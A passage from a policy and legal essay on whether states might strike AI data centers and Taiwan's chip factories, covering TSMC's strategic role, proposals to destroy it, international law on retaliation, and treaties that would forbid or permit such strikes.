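Jones estimates that Arizona provides 10 to 12 percent of TSMC's global supply. TSMC still ships those chips to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns bare chips into finished components. Until TSMC and its partners can package them in the United States, attacking or blockading Taiwan would hold up the Arizona chips too.

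Replacing the Taiwanese factories would take many years. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first fab is only now increasing production after five years of construction, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second was due to start receiving equipment in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. Matching the number of advanced wafers that Taiwan produces today would take eight to ten fabs the size of the first. TSMC plans 12 in Arizona as part of a $265 billion investment in the United States, according to *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026), so the finished complex might come close. A government in an emergency could waive permits and pay for faster work, but it would be building without the Taiwanese laboratories where TSMC develops each new process.

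Taiwan's rules require TSMC's foreign factories, including those in Arizona, to stay at least one generation behind its factories in Taiwan. In July, after President Trump said the United States could capture half of the world chip market, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, pointed to plans for 16 fabs in Taiwan and said the United States would never have that many, according to *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026). Kung has a political interest in saying so, since many Taiwanese hope the world's reliance on their factories will protect them. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks this "silicon shield" substantially raises the risks of attacking Taiwan but doesn't make the island invincible.

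The value of Taiwan's chip factories protects them less against retaliation for an American strike than against an invasion. A government that wants to conquer Taiwan may hesitate to damage the factories, but one that wants to hurt American AI has a reason to damage them because the United States relies on them so heavily. In the model of compute denial, early attacks on chip supply delayed the victim far longer than attacks on existing data centers.

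### What China would lose

China would also lose chips if TSMC stopped working. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris described TSMC as China's most important supplier. Chinese factories made only 6 percent of the semiconductors the country used in 2020. China has spent heavily to reduce this dependence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion of spending on its chip industry since 2014 and a further package in 2024 worth up to $47.5 billion.

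China still makes few AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it produced 1 to 4 percent as many as the United States in 2025 and will produce 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. The American total presumably includes chips that American companies design and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The percentage can fall while Chinese output grows if American supply grows faster.

China still relies on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, and an attack on TSMC would end both supplies. It would also hurt Chinese makers of phones, cars and other electronics.

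But in a contest with the United States, Beijing may care more about its relative position. Suppose American companies receive 100 new AI chips for every 2 that China makes itself. If Taiwan's output disappeared and only the tenth made in Arizona survived, American companies would receive about 10, and their advantage in new chips would shrink from 50:1 to 5:1. The actual effect would depend on packaging, how much Samsung and Intel could make, and whether China could still get foreign memory chips for its own processors. The United States would also keep its much larger stock of existing chips, so China would still be behind, but the gap would grow more slowly.

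American export controls weaken China's incentive to spare Taiwan's chip factories, because the fewer of their chips China can buy, the less it would lose if they were destroyed. So far, at least for AI, the controls have probably reduced China's stake in TSMC's survival more than China's own chip production has. If Chinese factories eventually supply most of the country's needs, the incentive could largely disappear.

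### Beijing's claim to the island

Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so by striking the island's chip factories it would destroy an industry it hopes to govern. Semiconductors account for roughly 20 percent of Taiwan's economy, according to the Stimson Center, and bombing the factories would impoverish people whom Beijing calls compatriots. It would also undermine Beijing's political strategy, which, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), tries to exploit divisions in Taiwan and directs its harshest threats at the governing party. An attack on the island's largest industry would hurt that party's opponents too.

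Beijing can put pressure on Taiwan without damaging its chip factories. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, the Chinese military begins live-fire exercises around the island in May 2027 and disrupts air travel. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping phones the main suppliers and customers of Taiwan's chipmakers to assure them that shipments, and fuel for the power plants that the fabs depend on, are secure. If China controlled access to the factories, it could decide who received the chips, which would give it more leverage than destroying them. Vogt and Kollars point out in their Modern War Institute article that companies are also building AI data centers in southern Taiwan, and that capturing these undamaged could become an aim of a Chinese invasion.

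China's claim to Taiwan predates the chip industry, and better Chinese fabs won't weaken it. But they would make TSMC less valuable to capture, and so would any reason to think that China could never run the captured factories. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then director of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that even if China got hold of the golden hen, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs." Chen was arguing that China had nothing to gain by seizing the factories, but if so, China would also have less reason to spare them.

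### The risk of a wider war

An attack on Taiwan might bring in American forces, and perhaps Japanese ones, but this deterrent has weakened, mainly for political and military reasons. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), President Trump has frozen a planned $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, calling it "a bargaining chip" with Beijing, and has repeatedly hinted that he is reluctant to defend a place 9,500 miles away. McKinney and Harris already thought in 2021 that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that the military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. Missile strikes on a few factories would take much less time than an invasion.

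Beijing would also weigh the risk differently if the United States had already bombed Chinese data centers. The two countries would be at war or close to it, so Beijing would consider only the additional harm from attacking Taiwan, which might still be large. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, has said that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year and bring global manufacturing to a standstill. China sells goods to many of the countries that would suffer, and its own chip production would not bring those customers back.

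China's progress in chips affects this restraint only indirectly, by making the economic damage easier to bear. The growth of chip production in Arizona could have a larger effect. The Stimson Center notes that some prominent Americans openly suggest Taiwan's fate will no longer matter once enough production has moved to the United States. If Beijing believed them, it would have less to fear from attacking Taiwan's factories, though an attack would also do less damage to American AI.

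### American talk of destroying the factories

Some Americans have proposed destroying TSMC's factories to keep them from China. The best-known proposal is *Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by McKinney and Harris in the US Army War College's journal. They wanted to deter an invasion without threatening a great-power war, by convincing Beijing that it would capture a ruined economy and damage its own.

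McKinney and Harris propose that the United States and Taiwan plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" for the island, above all for TSMC. To make the threat believable, the two governments might design a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States would offer refuge to Taiwanese chip engineers and organize sanctions on chip exports to China. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. They also suggest that Taiwan publicize plans to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including one in Shanghai that belongs to SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker.

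Their plan depends on the United States doing nothing that China would regard as an act of war. Taiwan would destroy its own property on its own territory after an invasion had begun. The article was the Army War College's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to DatacenterDynamics, and it drew strong criticism. Eric Chan wrote to the journal to dispute many of the article's points, according to the US Army War College. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objected that destroying the factories could hurt Taiwan more than China.

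Later versions left the decision to destroy the factories to Washington. In March 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, said that the United States and its allies would never "let those factories fall into Chinese hands," according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023). Asked whether the factories would really be gone, he said he couldn't imagine they would be intact. He compared destroying them to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which killed more than 1,000 sailors. France had surrendered to Germany, and Britain feared that the Germans would take the ships.

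At a conference in May 2023, Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, was asked how American chip policy could help deter China. He mentioned telling Beijing that "if you invade Taiwan, we're gonna blow up TSMC." According to Taipei Times (2023), he said this was an example, not necessarily the best strategy, and that the Taiwanese didn't like it. Flournoy, on the same panel, called it a terrible idea. Moulton replied that he wasn't promoting it, but that American policymakers were actively debating such things. A clip without most of this context then spread on Chinese social media.

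Before he became the Pentagon's top policy official in Trump's second term, Elbridge Colby wrote that disabling or destroying TSMC was "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan. He also said the choice was not Taiwan's alone, because the factories were "far too important for the rest of us."

Taiwan's government rejected the idea. Defense minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported. Foreign minister Joseph Wu blamed Chinese "cognitive warfare" for reports that many Americans wanted to bomb TSMC. The Taiwanese commentator Brian Hioe (2023) wrote that an American attack on the company would be an act of war and that Taiwan would resist it with force. He added that such proposals ignore what Taiwanese people might want.

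Beijing used the talk against Washington. Foreign minister Qin Gang asked why Washington was covertly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. The Global Times' *US ‘chip war’ puts Taiwan’s semiconductor sector in tough position* (2023) cited O'Brien and "Broken Nest" as evidence that some in the American elite had become hysterical. The Council's article argues that bombing the factories is unnecessary because they can't keep working without American and allied equipment and support, which Washington could withhold.

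In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, have ways to disable those machines if China invades Taiwan. ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could do so remotely, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024). South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* noted that both companies declined to comment. If the report is right, the United States would have little need to bomb the factories to keep China from using them. China has no such way to disable the machines, so it would have to use force or a blockade to keep the factories' chips from the United States.

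### Whether the talk weakens later objections

If China destroyed TSMC's factories in retaliation for an American attack, and Washington protested that they were civilian sites on which the whole world depends, Beijing could quote O'Brien and Colby. Both held that a state may destroy another people's factories, with or without their consent, to keep a rival from benefiting from them. They had in mind a China that had captured TSMC, but Beijing could apply the same argument to the United States, which already receives most of the advanced AI chips that TSMC makes.

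Washington would have two fairly good answers. The first is that O'Brien and Colby were discussing what to do after China had invaded Taiwan, whereas China would be striking an island that had attacked nobody. The second is that none of the three politicians and officials was speaking for the government at the time. The first answer is stronger, although Beijing would reply that the United States had also struck first and that the factories supplied the attacker. The second would be weaker if an official who had once defended the idea helped to run the war.

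These statements don't change the law, because the people who made them claimed no legal right to destroy the factories. They also don't weaken Taiwan's objection, since its defense minister had said he would not accept anyone destroying the factories. Taipei would weaken that objection somewhat if it adopted all of "Broken Nest," because it would then have announced that chip factories, including Chinese ones, are fair targets.

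O'Brien's example of the French fleet supports Beijing's case more than he probably intended. Britain was not at war with France, but it killed sailors of a recent ally because of what an enemy might do with their ships. If that is an acceptable model for Taiwan, the United States can't easily argue that a third party's property is off limits just because that party has done no wrong.

### Retaliation against a third party

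An American attack would give China a right of self-defense against the United States, but not against Taiwan, because selling chips is not an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that supplying weapons to rebels did not amount to an armed attack, and TSMC's sales of commercial chips to American companies are much further from one.

A war between the United States and China would not make Taiwan a participant either. Under a 1907 Hague convention on neutrality, the territory of neutral states is inviolable, and those states need not stop private companies from exporting goods, even munitions, to one side. If the same rules protect Taiwan, TSMC could keep selling to Nvidia throughout the war without giving China a right to bomb its factories.

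China's case would be stronger if American forces had used Taiwanese bases for the attack with Taipei's permission. Taiwan would then have taken part, so China could claim self-defense against it too. The natural targets would still be the bases. To attack a fab, China would have to show that the factory was a military objective and that destroying it was necessary to stop the attack, which is difficult when chips leaving the factory today may not reach an American data center for months. To argue that the fab was a military objective, China could cite the United States' long-held position that industries sustaining an enemy's war effort can qualify, though many other states reject this as too broad. China would also still need a right to use force against Taiwan.

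Iran has already retaliated on the territory of third parties by hitting Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, but those belonged to an American company. TSMC is Taiwanese, and its factories are the core of Taiwan's economy. Most of the immediate loss from a strike on them would fall on people who had no say in the American decision.

This makes an American first strike more dangerous for Taiwan than for the United States in one respect. A president who weighs only the likely damage to American territory will leave out much of the harm. In the threshold model, R should include harm to others the attacker depends on. The United States might not ask Taiwan before striking, and Taiwan would have little time to prepare.

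### Whether the law between states applies

Beijing would probably reject most of this reasoning, because it regards Taiwan as a Chinese province. The UN Charter's ban on force applies only between states. If Taiwan is not a state, Beijing can say that anything it does there is an internal matter that involves no third party and requires no claim of self-defense.

China claims Taiwan as its territory, so by its own account, striking the factories in retaliation for an American attack on Chinese industry would destroy more Chinese industry. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major incident leads toward secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. An American attack on data centers in mainland China meets none of these conditions. The law also requires the government to do its utmost to protect the lives and property of civilians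 in Taiwan. Even in a civil war, international humanitarian law prohibits a government from attacking civilian objects.

The contrary view is that Taiwan is a state, or close enough to one for the ban on force to protect it. It has some 23.5 million people, a defined territory, an army and an elected government, which lawyers usually look for in a state, and the People's Republic has never governed it. Its government says that it is already sovereign. But few governments recognize it as a state, the United States does not, and it has no seat at the United Nations. McKinney and Harris wanted Washington to restate that Taiwan's status is undetermined.

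Some lawyers argue that the ban on force covers any territory that has long had a stable government of its own, whether or not it is a state, because otherwise a state could start a major war and call it a domestic matter. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations offers some support by forbidding states to violate international lines of demarcation, such as armistice lines, by force. But it refers to lines that a state has agreed to or is otherwise bound to respect, and no armistice ever fixed one in the Taiwan Strait. The argument from stability is more convincing, because the two governments have ruled separately since 1949 and an attack across the strait would have the same effects on other countries as any other international war.

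Taiwan's status also affects who may help it. Article 51 refers to an armed attack against a member of the United Nations, which Taiwan is not. If Taiwan is a state, it has a right of self-defense under customary law, and other states may help defend it at its request. If it is a Chinese province, American forces defending it would be intervening in China.

If the law does protect Taiwan, a Chinese attack on TSMC would give Taiwan a new right of self-defense, and the proposal in "Broken Nest" to hit SMIC's factory in Shanghai would become relevant. Like any other victim replying in kind, Taiwan would have to show that destroying a chip factory would help stop the missiles. But Beijing would have little ground to object to an attack on China's chip industry after destroying Taiwan's because of something the United States did.

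## Agreements to forbid such strikes or to accept them

In every case discussed so far, one government attacked or might attack another without its consent. Two rivals could instead agree in advance on what each may do to the other's data centers. They could promise never to attack them, as India and Pakistan have done for nuclear sites, or agree on when an attack would be acceptable, as a draft treaty against superintelligence proposes.

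### The pact between India and Pakistan

Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak alarmed Pakistan, which had enrichment plants near the Indian border. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood 2024) describes several years of intelligence reports that India might bomb the plants. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. India was also nervous, according to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog 2024), because Pakistan had acquired American F-16s that might reach Indian reactors. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders said at a joint press conference that neither country would attack the other's nuclear sites, and in 1988 their governments signed a written agreement. The threat of retaliation in kind probably helped produce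 these commitments.

The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), available from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, has only three articles. Each country must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other, and from encouraging anyone else to take such action. The ban covers reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material, with no exception for wartime or for sites that help make bombs. Every January 1, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. The agreement has no provisions for inspections, penalties, or how a victim may respond.

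A promise not to bomb certain sites can work without inspections, because a bombing is hard to miss. The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange are harder to check. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* reports that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, and neither publishes its own.

The exchange has continued through the Kargil war of 1999, a long military standoff in 2002, and four days of air and missile strikes in May 2025. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that the exchange on January 1, 2026 was the 35th in a row. Neither country is confirmed to have attacked the other's nuclear sites. During the 2025 fighting, rumors spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, where some analysts think Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. India's air force denied the strike, and the IAEA said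 no Pakistani facility had leaked radiation.

Analysts disagree about how much credit the agreement deserves. The nuclear policy analyst Toby Dalton argues that it is mostly symbolic, since both countries now have nuclear weapons to deter an attack and satellites to find each other's sites. Mehmood replies that the agreement takes the decision to attack a nuclear site away from military commanders and gives it to political leaders, which slows decisions in a crisis. He also thinks it has let both armies protect their sites with modest defenses. The record is consistent with both views, because the two countries had not attacked each other's nuclear sites before 1988 either.

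### What existing rules protect

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. A power station loses this protection only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article also bans reprisals against these sites. China has joined the Protocol, but the United States, India and Pakistan have not.

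Akhtar and Neog point out that Article 56 covers only nuclear sites that generate electricity, so the agreement between India and Pakistan goes much further. African states adopted a similarly broad regional ban in the 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba. Diplomats also discussed a worldwide ban after the Osirak raid but never agreed on one.

Article 56 doesn't protect data centers, because destroying one doesn't flood a valley or spread fallout. The article covers reactors because bombing them is dangerous, but a government afraid of superintelligence thinks the danger lies in leaving a training cluster alone.

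The closest rule on cyberattacks is voluntary. In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed at the United Nations that a state should not conduct cyber operations that breach its obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

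Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so Washington and Beijing could both include their data centers. That designation makes sense for a cloud site that runs payments or hospital records, but it is harder to justify for a cluster training an unreleased model, which doesn't yet provide a service to the public. Because the norm refers back to existing law, it wouldn't clearly cover the kind of data poisoning that Corn and Jensen think might be lawful.

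States could try to extend the norm. UNIDIR sees an opportunity in the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum on digital security, where governments and the companies that own dual-use infrastructure could discuss how to protect it.

### What a pledge for data centers would need

The United States and China could copy much of the agreement between India and Pakistan, but that agreement protects only sites "in the other country." A copy would leave out American data centers in the Gulf and Malaysia and the Taiwanese fabs, which are all easier to attack than anything on the American mainland. Including the fabs would be especially awkward, since Beijing would have to promise the United States not to use force against part of an island it considers Chinese.

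The two governments would also have to decide which data centers to protect. Radioactive material identifies a nuclear site, but banks, armies and AI companies can all use similar buildings and chips. A country at war is unlikely to spare a building that runs its enemy's targeting software. The pledge could require each side to keep military work out of protected sites, or it could borrow the narrow exception in Article 56. That exception would protect sites with both military and civilian users better than the ordinary test for a military objective does, but neither government could easily check who was using the other's servers.

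Sabotage is a bigger problem because corrupted training data can ruin a model without damaging the building or the chips. The pledge would need to forbid interference with the work as well as damage to the site. Mehmood recommends that India and Pakistan add an explicit ban on cyberattacks against nuclear facilities. Even if the pledge covered sabotage, the victim might blame a failed training run on faulty software. A pledge would therefore work better against bombing than against covert operations, although the United States and China already have strong reasons to avoid bombing and are more likely to attempt covert operations.

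Lists of protected sites would probably give an attacker little help. Critics of the South Asian agreement have worried that its lists could make a surprise attack easier, though Mehmood concludes that they don't leave the sites dangerously vulnerable. An equal exchange would reveal more about China's sites than about American ones, which are better documented. The lists could give coordinates without revealing what each site is doing, such as which one is training the most advanced model, which is the sensitive information. The two governments could also keep their lists private, as India and Pakistan do.

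China might still refuse a pledge not to strike data centers. According to NTI, India has repeatedly proposed extending its agreement with Pakistan to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has always refused. Mehmood thinks a much broader agreement would upset the balance between reassurance and deterrence that makes the present one attractive. A pledge on data centers would resemble that broader agreement. China has far less AI compute than the United States and may want to keep American data centers at risk to deter attacks on itself. Washington would have more property to protect, but it would have to give up the strikes Stokes wants it to consider.

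Both countries would gain if they believed the pledge, because each would have less reason to bury or harden its data centers, which would alarm the other.

If A bombed B's cluster despite having signed such a pledge, B could cite the pledge against A. Under the general law of treaties, B could also suspend its own promise to spare A's data centers, but suspending it wouldn't by itself make a counterstrike lawful.

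### A treaty that permits strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made the idea of bombing data centers by agreement widely known. It proposed an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, enforced by airstrikes on large clusters of AI chips in countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. In an online discussion of the article, a reader objected that the proposal went well beyond enforcing a treaty because it meant attacking countries that had never signed one.

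In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and put a draft treaty online to accompany it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a very similar text with a commentary. Under this version, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

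Article XII of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* sets the rules on force and calls attacks on forbidden projects "protective actions." Any member state may take one if it has credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, or imminently intends to, even in a country that hasn't joined. The state should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but it may skip these in an emergency or when time is short.

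The member may then sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, as far as necessary and proportionate. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. The treaty's executive council reviews the attack afterward.

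If all of this worked, B would have no good argument for striking back after A struck its forbidden cluster, because B had agreed to the rule in advance. The rule would also apply to American laboratories, which is an advantage over the strikes Stokes discusses.

### What consent can and can't settle

The promise not to retaliate depends on the evidence for the strike. Suppose the United States bombs a Chinese data center because its spies report a training run above the limit, and China says the run was smaller and had approval. China can argue that the attack was not "measured" and that its promise therefore doesn't apply. Each government would then think it was upholding the treaty. The council could eventually decide, but in Scher and colleagues' version its first members are the United States and China.

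That version also makes a site harder to inspect than to bomb. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the executive council, so China could block an inspection on its own territory, while an attack requires no vote. Scher and colleagues want to leave states free to act quickly, and they set short deadlines, including five days to explain a suspected violation, in the hope that members will wait for a ruling. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. But if China had to admit inspectors before anyone could bomb its data center, there would be much less room to dispute what was inside.

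International law allows a government to consent to foreign force on its territory, for instance when it invites an ally's troops. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years in advance still binds a government that objects to the actual attack. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes, but the members' assembly has to make that decision, whereas Article XII leaves it to a single state. If the treaty conflicted with a member's obligations under the UN Charter, the Charter would prevail.

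A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it left. Other members could still attack it later if it pursued superintelligence.

Consent can't justify attacks on countries that never joined the agreement. For those, the draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defense. Members can agree to regard AI development as an armed attack, but they can't impose that definition on anyone else. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions, but it did not authorize Stuxnet or the 2025 strikes, and Russia and China denied that its resolutions permitted the bombing of Iraq. The attacks show that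 powerful states sometimes target weapons programs, but they don't establish a right to do so.

A non-member whose data center was bombed would therefore have a right of self-defense and would not have promised to refrain from using it. The treaty's clause against reprisals would not protect an attacker from a nuclear-armed non-member, the case where protection is most needed.

The Security Council could close this gap by authorizing the strike. With the United States and China behind the treaty, only Britain, France and Russia could veto such a resolution. Under the draft, an appeal to the Council is one of several things to try before attacking, but the Council's approval is not required. Requiring approval would put strikes on non-members on a much firmer legal footing. But getting it would take time, and if Russia stayed outside the treaty, it could veto any resolution authorizing a strike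 on itself.

### The conflict between a ban and enforcement

| What one member attacks | Under a mutual ban | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A member's data center that obeys the treaty's limits | A violation | A violation |
| A member's data center training a forbidden model | Still a violation | Permitted as a last resort, and the victim has promised not to retaliate |
| A non-member's data center training a forbidden model | Not covered | Permitted between members, but the victim keeps its right of self-defense |

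The two approaches conflict over the projects that worry people most, because a simple ban on strikes protects data centers regardless of what they are used to build, while the draft treaty depends on the ability to destroy the ones used for those projects.

India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, but limits on their nuclear programs did not follow. According to Mehmood, the Reagan administration hoped that removing the fear of attack would let the two countries discuss such limits. Some scholars think India accepted Pakistan's program to legitimize its own, but Mehmood finds that the aim was to build trust. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a decade after they made the agreement.

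Someone who mainly fears war between the two countries can consider that a success, but someone who believes a single superintelligence could kill everyone would consider a similar result for AI a disaster. The choice between a ban and enforcement therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the forbidden projects are, and governments disagree about that.

A ban would also remove the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends, while Article XII would keep that threat and add agreed limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which favors a coordinated halt, rates the risk of war as high when countries restrain each other through sabotage and low under a halt. The low rating is plausible if nearly every country capable of advanced AI joins. If a nuclear power stayed out, enforcing the halt could itself start a war.

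A compromise would protect only data centers that admit inspectors and obey agreed limits. A partial precedent dates from the early 1980s, when the Conference on Disarmament reportedly drafted provisions against attacks on nuclear facilities, including specific protection for those under IAEA safeguards. A similar agreement for AI would give governments a reason to declare their data centers, since undeclared ones would have no special protection. Violations would also be easier to judge, because few governments would accept an excuse for bombing a site that inspectors had just approved.

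The inspectors would learn far more than the coordinates on an Indian or Pakistani list, and a government might fear that its rival would use the information in an attack. The two sides would also need a body that both trusted to decide when a site had lost its protection. If one side could decide that alone, the other would be little safer than without a treaty.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

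The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not publicly about attacks on data centers. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, and neither text mentions attacks on computing infrastructure. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

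The published wording doesn't define an "incident." If the term includes a suspected break-in at a training cluster, a government that found an intruder could use the channel to ask about it before assuming that a larger attack had begun, though the other side wouldn't be obliged to answer truthfully.

A pledge could begin as a public statement rather than a treaty. The leaders of India and Pakistan made theirs at a press conference, three years before their governments had a text to sign. Trump and Xi could make a similar statement about data centers without first agreeing on how to define or inspect them.
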